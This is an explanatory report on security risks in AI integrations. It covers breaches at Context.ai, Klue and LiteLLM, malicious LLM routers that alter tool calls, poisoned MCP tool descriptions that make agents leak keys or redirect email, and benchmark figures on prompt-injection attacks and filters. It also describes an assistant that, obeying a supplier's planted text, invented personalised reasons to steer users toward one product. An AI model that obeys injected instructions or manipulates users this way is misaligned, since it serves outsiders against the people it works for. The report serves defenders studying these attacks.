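Some of Context.ai's customers had signed up for its AI office product on their own. One of them worked at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, and had given the product access to a work Google account.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the attack to around February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. In March the attacker used the stolen data to enter Context.ai's cloud environment and took its users' OAuth tokens. The attacker then used the Vercel employee's token to get into that person's Google account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems.

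Vercel's customers store their applications' settings on its platform, including passwords and keys for other services. A customer could mark a setting as sensitive, which restricted access to it, but this was off by default. The attacker could read unmarked settings in a limited number of customers' projects. Those customers had no dealings with Context.ai.

Context.ai detected the intrusion in March and stopped it, but didn't realize that the tokens were gone until Vercel investigated. Vercel told its customers on April 19, about two months after the infection. (Trend Micro's first version of events had the attackers inside for 22 months. It corrected this two days after Vercel's announcement.)

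### Klue

Klue sells an AI platform that gathers information about a company's competitors and turns it into short briefings for sales staff. According to Martin's *OAuth Hacks Return*, Klue has 500 corporate customers, including Gainsight.

On June 11, 2026, an attacker used a stolen GitHub access token to add code to Klue's integration service, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). The code collected the tokens that Klue held for its customers' other systems. CrowdStrike, which investigated the break-in, could not establish how the attacker got the GitHub token. Huntress, a security company and Klue customer, had earlier traced the break-in to a credential that Klue created for an experimental integration and never switched off, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*.

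The customers' tokens gave access to whatever each customer had let Klue read. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists nine connected platforms, including Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and Zoom. The confirmed thefts were mainly of Salesforce data, including business contacts, support cases and sales reports. Gong, which records sales calls and also connected to Klue, reported in *Klue Security Incident* (2026) that it had found no direct impact on recordings or transcripts.

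McCabe and Feminella (2026), in *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft*, observed automated queries stealing data over roughly 24 hours, with nearly a thousand in one 15-minute period. They point out that companies watch integration accounts much less closely than employee accounts. Klue found no sign of the attacker in its systems after June 12.

Accounts agree that the warning came from outside Klue but conflict on who noticed the breach first. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, credits ReliaQuest, the security company where McCabe and Feminella work. Klue's later summary says Salesforce alerted it on June 12. This is consistent with Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026), which reports that the company's own teams detected unusual activity. Klue's summary is probably more reliable because it followed a full investigation.

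### The poisoned LiteLLM releases

Attackers can also get a vendor's keys through the software it installs. LiteLLM is an open-source LLM router that companies use to connect to OpenAI, Anthropic and other model providers. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and keys.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that LiteLLM's developers used to scan software for known weaknesses. As Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* explains, Aqua had disclosed a theft of credentials on March 1 but left a gap when it replaced them. On March 19, attackers used credentials that still worked to put malicious code into Trivy.

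In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that let the attackers continue. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, all the build steps shared one environment, and the keys for publishing new releases were stored there permanently. When the compromised scanner ran, it could read those keys. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, bypassing the normal release process.

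The malicious code searched a computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attack did not affect users of its hosted service, users of its official Docker image (a ready-made package with fixed versions of its components), or people who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious LiteLLM code was quarantined 2 hours and 32 minutes after it was uploaded. LiteLLM puts the time at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is the better one to use because PyPI ran the registry and breaks the time down into stages. FutureSearch sent PyPI the first report, which arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. One of its researchers had found the problem by accident (*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, 2026).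 A mistake in the malicious code made computers run out of memory. Trend Micro thinks the theft could otherwise have gone on for days or weeks.

People and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 258,000 over the same period, and concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. There must be far fewer victims than downloads, since one build system can download a package many times a day.

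In late August, Australian police charged two men over their alleged roles in TeamPCP, the group blamed for the attack. The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* reports that they face 14 charges between them. Police estimate that the group's whole campaign, which included the LiteLLM attack, compromised more than 1,000 organizations and exposed over 500,000 credentials.

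### What does the language model add?

None of these attacks depended on a model. The attackers used stolen developer credentials, malware and a tampered software package, all methods that were familiar before companies connected chatbots to their sales data. Trend Micro argues that criminals have no reason to develop an elaborate attack on a model when a poisoned package gives them the same access or more. Defenses against injection would not have helped. For example, a person who approves every email an agent sends would not see queries from an attacker who already has the token.

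AI products can still make such a theft worse, most clearly by keeping many keys in one place. An application that uses one model provider needs one key, while a router that serves a whole company may hold keys for many providers, often alongside cloud credentials. Trend Micro found no sign that TeamPCP had set out to attack AI systems in particular, but LiteLLM was an especially valuable target once the group reached it.

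AI integrations probably get broader permissions too. A fixed mapping that copies delivery dates needs access to only a few fields, but an assistant that answers open-ended questions is more useful the more mailboxes and folders it can read, so customers have a reason to approve more access than they would for older software. The breaches don't prove this, though, because many ordinary integrations also ask for wide access, and nobody has published a comparison of what data AI and non-AI vendors could access.

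Companies kept support cases and sales notes in Salesforce long before vendors added models. But models can use free text that fixed mappings couldn't, so there is now more reason to collect it and pass it to other vendors. People write things in free text, including passwords, that would never appear in an order form.

(Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had helped the attackers work faster. Rauch's evidence was their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems, which skilled people with good scripts might also have managed.)

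### Limiting what a stolen key can open

The most direct protection is to limit what each token can do. If the retailer's token only lets the vendor update delivery dates on open orders, a thief can't use it to read the customer list. In a small example from Google's account of Drift, the email tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the attacker couldn't read the rest of a company's mail. But a vendor may need wide access to provide the service its customers pay for.

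A customer can also restrict which internet addresses a token works from. Drift's legitimate requests all came from a published set of addresses, and Salesloft told customers to treat a successful connection from anywhere else as suspicious. Blocking such connections would have stopped a thief from using the tokens on another computer. McCabe and Feminella recommend the same restriction after Klue. It wouldn't stop misuse from the vendor's own servers, so customers still need to keep the token's permissions narrow.

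Short-lived tokens help most when some time passes between a token's theft and its use. OAuth commonly pairs an access token, which opens the data and may expire within hours, with a refresh token, which lets the vendor get new access tokens without asking the customer again. Klue's attacker took both, so shortening the life of the access token alone would have achieved little. Even a refresh token that expired after a week would have outlasted the theft, which took about a day.

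The case for short-lived credentials is stronger inside the vendor, where several of these attacks began. Klue has banned the type of GitHub token that the attacker used and moved to credentials that expire automatically. LiteLLM has adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which issues a short-lived token when a developer publishes a release. An attacker who stole such a token would have to use it almost immediately, and the build system would hold no permanent publishing key to steal.

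An inventory of grants lists the outside apps that have access to a company's systems, who approved them and what they can do. Microsoft suggests looking for apps that have unusually wide permissions or that nobody has used in 90 days. It sells software that does this, but the advice is sensible without the product. Trend Micro goes further and recommends that companies treat every approved app as a supplier, reviewing it before approval and at intervals afterward. That might have caught the Vercel employee's use of a consumer AI tool, but it could not have revealed the forgotten credential at Klue, which only Klue could have found.

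For installed software, the main precaution is to pin dependencies, which means specifying the exact version of every package a program uses. A version number alone isn't enough, because attackers can change the code it points to. In the Trivy attack, they replaced the code behind 76 of 77 existing version labels in one of Trivy's components, so builds that specified an old version could receive new code. PyPI recommends a lock file that records a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents that changes if the contents do. The lock file also has to cover packages that other packages depend on, since some people installed LiteLLM without knowing they used it.

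PyPI also suggests a cooldown, a setting that refuses any release younger than, for example, three days. This would have kept out both poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which were removed within hours. But a cooldown also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI advises companies to pair it with a tool that looks for known flaws and lets security updates through. Cooldowns also work only if someone examines new releases during the wait, and PyPI relies on outside researchers to scan them as they appear.

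### Who has to tell whom

The owner of the data is often several companies away from the break-in. The records that the attacker accessed with Klue's tokens belonged to Klue's customers, and many of the people named in them were customers of those customers. LastPass, which makes a password manager, learned of the breach on June 12 and later told its own customers that the attacker had seen their contact details and support cases. ControlUp's *Klue Third-Party Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reproduces an email that the company sent to its customers two weeks after the discovery. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) gives several of the dates in between.

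| Date in June 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The attacker began to query customers' systems | Datadog Security Labs |
| 12 | Salesforce alerted Klue | Klue |
| 13 | Klue sent a general alert to its customers | Datadog Security Labs |
| 16 | Extortion emails began to reach affected companies | Datadog Security Labs |
| 17 | Salesforce announced that it had disabled Klue's app | Salesforce |
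| 19 | Klue made its first detailed public statement | Poireault |
| 26 | ControlUp emailed its affected customers | ControlUp |

Klue alerted its direct customers within about two days, which was fast compared with the other cases. Its public statement came six days later and followed reports by outside security companies, according to *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026). The delay mattered to people further down the chain because they had no relationship with Klue and would not have received its alert.

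Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use personal data generally has to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A vendor that handles the data for that company has to inform it without undue delay. The retailer in the late delivery example would therefore still have to report a theft of its customers' personal data, even though the break-in happened at its vendor. Companies may not become aware of a theft until the vendor tells them, so a slow vendor also delays their reports to the regulator.

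The GDPR covers personal data, so it mostly doesn't apply to stolen prices or order quantities. For those, the supplier mostly depends on its contract with the retailer, and the retailer on its contract with the vendor. FINRA's alert about Klue advises brokerage firms to ask whether they or any of their critical vendors use Klue, but it creates no new legal duty. A contract could require the vendor to disclose whether it uses Klue and to pass on warnings from its own suppliers by a fixed deadline.

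Sometimes the earliest warning comes from a company outside the chain. One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had sent an alert about a leaked key on April 10, nine days before Vercel's announcement, and that the key had been stored only on Vercel. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then. Still, Trend Micro advises security teams to treat such alerts as urgent, because the customer can cancel the key without waiting to find out which supplier lost it.

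## Can the services between an application and its model alter what passes?

Many applications reach their language model through an LLM router, and whoever runs the router can read and change both the requests and the answers. Researchers tested 428 routers, most of them free, in early 2026 and found that nine put malicious code into the answers. A later test of 20 paid routers found no such code, though some returned tool calls that the customer had switched off or reported far more text than the customer had sent. Agents also depend on tools that outsiders write, and in 2025 the author of one such tool used it to copy its users' email.

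### What a router can see

When an application connects directly to a model provider, encryption protects the traffic along the whole route. A router between them splits that route into two encrypted connections. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, explain that the router decrypts each request before forwarding it and does the same with each answer, so it holds the full text in both directions. The operator doesn't have to break any encryption, because the customer chose to send the data there.

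Routers read the traffic they carry for legitimate reasons, such as converting requests from one provider's format to another's, reusing stored answers, and switching providers when one is down. They also let a company use many models with a single key, and some people use them because a provider doesn't sell in their country. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on the larger test, notes that routers range from Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service to anonymous resellers.

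If the vendor in the late delivery example uses a router, the model could correctly extract 240 cartons and the router could change the number to 400 before the vendor's software receives it. A router used by the retailer could alter a tool call, the structured message in which a model names a tool and its inputs, so that the agent's email goes to a different address. Testing the model wouldn't reveal the problem in either case, because the model would have worked correctly.

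Neither company could prove that the answer had changed, because the major providers don't sign their models' tool calls. (A later section covers such signatures, along with designs like the one in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) that keep a router's operator from seeing the traffic.)

Routers can also form chains, as when a small reseller buys access from a larger one. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* says that customers typically set up only the first router and can't see the others. A company could check its own router carefully and still not know who else reads its suppliers' messages.

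### Two tests with different results

For *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted stores, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in a sealed-off environment, carried out every tool call that came back, and watched for harmful effects. They also planted keys in the traffic and checked whether anyone used them.

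One paid router and eight free ones replaced a command or a software package with one that an attacker controlled. Two of the nine did this only under certain conditions, which a short test could miss, so the researchers may have missed others. Someone used planted AWS keys after they had passed through 17 of the free routers. A planted cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50 was also emptied.

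It is hard to say who took the keys. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) notes that any router further along a chain could have leaked them, and that an automated scanner could have set off the same alarm. This uncertainty matters for blaming a particular operator, but the customer's key is compromised in either case.

Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other operators began sending their customers' traffic through them. The researchers could see 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which contained 99 passwords and keys. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking anyone. This is probably the study's most worrying result, because the sessions belonged to real users who had no way to see that their traffic went through the decoys.

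Wu and colleagues tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and published their results in November 2026. They sent the same requests to the routers and to the models' official services. They confirmed no injection among 3,332 answers to ordinary questions about code and software setup.

The researchers did find other discrepancies, including 30 calls to a dummy tool that four routers returned even though the request had switched tools off. One router returned 24 of them, and no such calls appeared when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. A router may have changed something, or the model may have ignored the setting.

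Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. Tokens are the pieces of text that providers count and charge for. For one question, the official service counted 36 tokens and three of the routers counted about 4,400. The routers may have added hidden instructions or reported false numbers, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. Hidden instructions would be a serious problem for an integration vendor, because the model would receive a different prompt from the one the vendor had tested.

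Seven of the ten cheaper routers also differed noticeably in accuracy from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. On one cheap router, Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the questions right, against 100% through the official service. The operator may have substituted a cheaper model, though changing the model's instructions could have the same effect. The researchers had picked questions that cheaper models tend to get wrong, so accuracy would probably drop less on a supplier's email. Still, a vendor that measured its extraction errors on one model could be getting answers from another.

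| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Routers | 28 paid, 400 free | 20 paid |
| Where they came from | Mostly Chinese-language marketplaces and communities | Services with an English interface that accept cards or PayPal |
| Test | A coding agent with tools and planted keys | Single requests with no secrets |
| Returned commands | Researchers ran them in a sealed-off environment | Researchers did not run them |
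| Malicious code | From 9 of 428 routers | In 0 of 3,332 answers |

These figures should not be combined into one rate, as Wu and colleagues warn, because one counts routers and the other counts answers. Wu and colleagues sent single questions, so they might have missed a router that attacks only agents working on long tasks, and their test could not have detected a stolen key. Liu and colleagues didn't compare token counts or answer quality with the official services, so nobody knows how their 428 routers would have compared.

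The results are consistent with each other. If 2.1% of all routers were malicious, the same share as nine out of 428, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. The later study is therefore weak evidence that routers have become safer, even before allowing for the different samples.

Both studies mainly cover services that individuals can sign up for. Liu and colleagues left out enterprise and invitation-only routers, and Wu and colleagues left out any service that required a company account. A large integration vendor is more likely to use a cloud company's router under contract, or to run its own. The operator is then no longer anonymous, but the router still handles the traffic and holds the keys, which is why the poisoned LiteLLM releases were so dangerous.

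### What coding agents do with an altered answer

A malicious tool call does harm only if the agent carries it out. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) put their own router between the models and four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The router inserted one malicious tool call into each run. They tested 400 different calls on three programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per setup.

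None of the agents' built-in settings that they tested blocked a single call. These included modes in which the agent was supposed only to plan, and modes in which a model reviewed each action first. Claude Code's planning mode depended on telling the model not to act, which had no effect on a call that the model never wrote. The automatic reviews failed partly because the review requests went through the same router. (Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so the result says little about human approval.)

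They then added two checks to Claude Code. A list of permitted websites and software packages stopped between 31% and 44% of the harmful calls. A separate reviewing model, connected directly to its provider, stopped between 39% and 64%. Both checks also interfered with legitimate work. At least 30% of the calls blocked by the list were harmless.

Liu and colleagues had tried a similar list, and it stopped all of their test attacks. But in a further test, an attacker who knew about the list got past it every time. Fu and colleagues used a wider range of harmful calls, including some that only introduced faulty code, which a list of websites and packages cannot detect. The perfect score in the earlier test was probably due more to the choice of attacks than to the strength of the defense.

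Users might not notice anything, because the agents still did most of what they were asked to do. Success rates on the programming tasks fell by about one to seven percentage points, depending on the model.

These findings apply to developer tools, which can run almost any command. The retailer's agent can only look up accounts and send email, so a malicious router could misuse those two abilities but could not make the agent install software. A check on the agent's tool calls should also be easier to write, since the retailer knows which addresses its suppliers use.

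### Instructions in tool descriptions

A company that connects directly to its model provider still has to trust the makers of its agent's tools. The model chooses among an MCP server's tools by their written descriptions, and whoever runs the server can put instructions in those descriptions. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated this on Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description made the agent read files containing access keys and send their contents. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show what the agent was about to send.

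In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one. A tool description on the malicious server caused the agent to send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent didn't have to call the malicious tool, so a log of its tool calls could show only the trusted one.

A server can also change a description after the customer has approved it. Invariant Labs recommends that the agent's software keep a checksum of each description and stop if the description changes. Checksums protect companies against altered software packages in the same way.

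Invariant Labs lists Zapier among the affected systems, which would bring the problem directly into business integration, but both of its published experiments used Cursor, and it sells protection for agents. A 2026 guide from Microsoft's incident response team is better evidence that the problem matters to businesses. It covers attacks through MCP tools, which the team calls the fastest-growing part of the supply chain for agents. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) reports the guide's central warning, that a poisoned description can make a company's agent leak data through tool calls the company has already approved.

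In *Les Dissonances*, a paper from a February 2026 security conference, Li, Cui and colleagues measured how often one tool can interfere with another. They used a program to create malicious companions for each of 66 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular kits for building agents. With at least 75% of the tools, the agent ran the malicious companion as part of its task. In 72% of those cases the companion could collect data from the original tool, and in 68% it could corrupt the results.

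The experiment assumed that a developer had already installed the malicious tool. Li and colleagues think this is realistic because the kits encourage developers to import tools in bundles, and volunteers contribute many of these tools with little security review. Customers of commercial integration platforms are less exposed because the vendor usually chooses the connectors, but the vendor's own developers may use the same kits.

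### The postmark-mcp package

Businesses use Postmark to send email from their software. In 2025, someone copied the code of Postmark's MCP server and published it on the npm registry as "postmark-mcp". The first 15 versions worked normally. According to Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package, the next version secretly sent a blind copy of each email to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, 2025.

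Koi, the security company that discovered the change, estimated that the package was downloaded 1,500 times a week and that about 300 organizations were together leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi admits that these are guesses. It assumed that one download in five was in active use and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, barely more than Koi's figure for one week. Some of these may have been repeat downloads, so the number of victims may have been well below 300.

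The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but copies already installed kept working. Users had to remove these themselves and replace any passwords they had sent by email.

The attack worked without tricking a model. When the agent called the tool to send an email, the tool sent it and reported success. Of the tool attacks described here, this one is the most relevant to companies that exchange data, because the tool handled invoices and other ordinary business mail. If the retailer's agent had used this tool, the attacker would have received a copy of everything the agent wrote to suppliers, and the suppliers could not have noticed.

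### How well scanners find malicious tools

Koi says its scanner flagged the change in postmark-mcp. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested several other scanners. They created 1,300 malicious tools and hid malicious code in 5,727 real ones. The harmful behavior ranged from stealing data to deleting files and wasting computing power. They also ran the scanners on 1,147 collections of harmless tools to count false alarms.

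VirusTotal, a widely used service that checks files with many antivirus programs, missed nearly all the malicious tools. The researchers then counted a tool as caught if any of the six scanners flagged it, and found that the scanners still missed about 26% of the purpose-built tools and 8% of the real tools with hidden code. The scanners also flagged about two thirds of the harmless collections, so a company that relied on them would reject most of the tools it wanted.

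The results are better for data theft alone. Cisco's scanner caught at least 93% of the purpose-built tools that sent data to an outside server, and at least 80% of the real tools with such code hidden in them. It raised a false alarm for fewer than 2% of the harmless collections in any category. The scanner missed most tools that deleted files or wasted computing power, so it is useful only to a company that knows which harm to look for.

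These scanners read a tool's code, and the test used public tools written in Python. Many business tools run on the vendor's own servers, where the customer can't inspect the code. The customer then has to rely on the vendor, a contract, and limits on what the tool can reach.

### When a supplier's own content steers the agent

A supplier can influence a customer's agent without a router or a malicious tool by putting instructions in its own product description, which the agent reads while comparing offers. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with GPT-5 as the assistant and six models playing users. The assistant could access information about the user and recommend one of three products, and the user made the final choice.

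In three simulated environments, the researchers compared neutral text about one product with text that told the assistant to favor it, explain why it suited the particular user, and offer help with the next steps. The share of users who chose the product rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three environments. The largest average increase was from 9.5% to 86.9%.

The supplier knew nothing about the users. It gave the same instructions for everyone, and the assistant added personal reasons based on information it was allowed to see. When the researchers showed 43 of the recommendations to simulated users again, 91% accepted those with correct personal reasons, and 56% accepted those without them. Making the recommendations longer without adding personal reasons raised acceptance only to 60%.

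The users were models and the tasks were invented, so real buyers might be harder to persuade. Every product also met the user's basic requirements. When the favored product was worse than the others on quality and cost, fewer users chose it, though some still did. The study covered personal assistants, but a retailer's purchasing agent that compares carriers or suppliers would be in a similar position.

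The usual protections would do little against this. No private data leaves the company, and the agent stays within its permissions. A person still approves the purchase, but after reading a well-argued recommendation that may be accurate in every detail. A retailer could have software rank the offers by price and delivery time and compare the ranking with the agent's choice. This would at least show the retailer when the agent had preferred a supplier because of the supplier's own text.

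## How reliably can models and filters tell instructions from data?

Language models now ignore most of the instructions that outsiders hide in data, and separate filters catch some of the rest. These defenses work well against known attacks but much less well against an attacker who can study them and try many times. Filters also raise false alarms, which are a serious problem for integration middleware because hardly anyone reads the records that pass through it.

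### Three ways to separate instructions from data

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), point out that models have no way to mark which parts of their input text have authority.

Microsoft's Spotlighting is meant to supply such a mark. Software changes the outside text before the model sees it, and the model's standing instructions tell it not to obey anything in the changed part. Microsoft describes three versions. Delimiting puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the email. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout the email, so that every part is recognizable as outside text. Encoding converts the whole email into a code such as base64, which the model can read but which looks nothing like the developer's instructions. The versions differ in how easy they are to add, how well they prevent injections and how much they interfere with the task. For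 example, a model that has to decode an email before extracting the delivery date may make a decoding error and get the date wrong.

Schneier and Raghavan object that attackers can write delimiters too. A random delimiter largely prevents this, because an outsider can't know it in advance. But the model still reads the text between the delimiters and may follow instructions in it.

Model developers can also train a model to rank the sources of its instructions. The developer's standing instructions come first and the user's request second, and the model should not follow instructions that appear in documents or tool results. The model trains on examples in which these sources conflict and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing and strengthening agents, distinguishes this from teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. The model only has to refuse when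 the user is the attacker, but if an attacker has planted a paragraph in a supplier's email, it has to ignore that paragraph and still use the rest.

The model learns the ranking in training, so the ranking can fail in a way that an access rule would not. Schneier and Raghavan note that attackers can claim a higher rank. An integration vendor usually can't do this training itself because the model belongs to another company, so it has to choose among the models on offer.

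The vendor can put a separate filter in front of the model. Some filters are detectors, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. When it flags text, the application has to block the text or respond in some other way.

Other filters delete suspicious passages and pass on the rest. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this, using examples of harmless and contaminated text, each paired with the correct cleaned version. Ordinary messages are full of commands (one email in their tests was a to-do list for the week), so DataFilter can't delete them all. It also reads the user's request and removes only commands that seem malicious or unrelated to it.

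A cleaner suits middleware because it deletes suspect text from a delivery notice and lets the rest through. But the vendor's cleaner is given only the vendor's task. If that task is to extract a date and a quantity, the cleaner may delete the supplier's request to confirm by Friday as unrelated.

### What an attack success rate measures

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives agents multi-step tasks and hides instructions in the results their tools return. Such benchmarks usually pair a user's task with an attacker's task, as *AutoPI* (2026) explains, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. AgentDojo also scores the user's task, which matters because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect security score.

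On average over AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, DataFilter cut the attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2% and reduced the models' usefulness by about 1%. The best competing filter, which asked an OpenAI model to find the injections, left a success rate of 5.9% and reduced usefulness by 4.1%. Repeating the user's instruction after the data left a success rate of 22.8%. Wang and colleagues also found that detectors tend to reject harmless input. They did not test attacks refined automatically through many queries, and they concede that the most advanced of these can break every existing defense, including theirs.

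An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate against that 2025 model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were lower, probably because some of the test situations were much harder to attack than others. A company therefore can't calculate its risk over a year of supplier emails from only a published rate for one attempt.

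Attack success also depends on the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time and a series of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time.

### Results from late 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. One set uses a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, and chose ones that worked on many models.

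An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. For most of the other models, it was between 24% and 53%. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% on tool-use tasks, which most resemble the work of the retailer's agent.

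Anthropic had turned off its injection filters in this test, while Gray Swan tested other companies' models in their public versions, with whatever protections those include. This difference should have favored the competitors, if anything. But all these attacks were fixed in advance, and changing the collection can move a score considerably. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 at 15 attempts. By September, the collection had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%.

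Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the tests, using earlier Claude models, before running it against the new ones. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Injection filters off | Injection filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser tasks, with attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 110 |
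| Operating a computer through its screen, with Shade | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Coding, with Shade | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, with a stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |

The filters inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic also switched on a classifier that can block the agent's actions, so an attack had to get past both.

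The coding results reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, more than Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1 when another of Anthropic's safety classifiers judges a request risky. Every success by the stronger Shade came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A vendor that chooses a resistant model may therefore get some answers from a less resistant one, much like the customers of routers that seemed to substitute cheaper models. Supplier messages would probably trigger this switch less often than code does, since in Gray Swan's benchmark it affected about half of the coding runs but under 10% of the runs with tools.

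Later models seem at least as resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. This improvement matters for middleware because a vendor may prefer a cheap model for millions of short extractions.

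It is still difficult to compare models from different developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another developer's model, describes a Shade test with 85 recorded agent sessions. It warns that replaying a session on a different model can cause unexpected behavior, and that Shade had trained against Claude models, so its attacks may work less well on other models. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on an October study of 14 models and proposes combining adaptive attacks with changing one variable at a time. This makes it easier to tell whether a better score comes from the model, its instructions or a filter.

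### When the attacker adapts to the defense

A published defense usually looks best in its first tests, because its designers test it against existing attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues that Anthropic cites, reports that stronger attacks adapted to the defenses got past published protections against injection. *AutoPI* notes that tests with adapted attacks have repeatedly overturned good scores, and reports its own success rates by number of attempts.

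Defenders have responded partly by inviting attacks. Microsoft ran a public contest in which more than 800 people tried to defeat injection defenses, and released the more than 370,000 prompts they submitted. It has also developed TaskTracker, which looks for signs of injection in the model's internal activity instead of in the text. Anthropic now uses adaptive attackers in its tests and has made the stronger Shade its main coding test.

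Anthropic argues that these tests are harsher than real attacks. Shade trains on the exact scenarios it will attack and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This partly holds for the late delivery example, because the supplier can't see the vendor's prompts or the retailer's agent and often wouldn't learn why an attempt failed. But suppliers send messages every day, so repeated attempts would look like ordinary business unless someone examined the text.

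### Ten hostile records in a million

Suppose an integration vendor processes a million records a day, and ten of them contain hostile instructions. (Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight in a million public web pages, though the rate in business messages may well differ.) The vendor's filter catches 99% of the hostile records and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

On an average day, the filter catches 9.9 of the ten hostile records. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,990, which is about 5,000. The share of alarms that are real is:

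9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.2%

The filter is right about more than 99% of all records, but only about one alarm in 500 is real because harmless records outnumber hostile ones by almost 100,000 to one. To make half of the alarms real, the vendor would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.001%, a 500-fold improvement.

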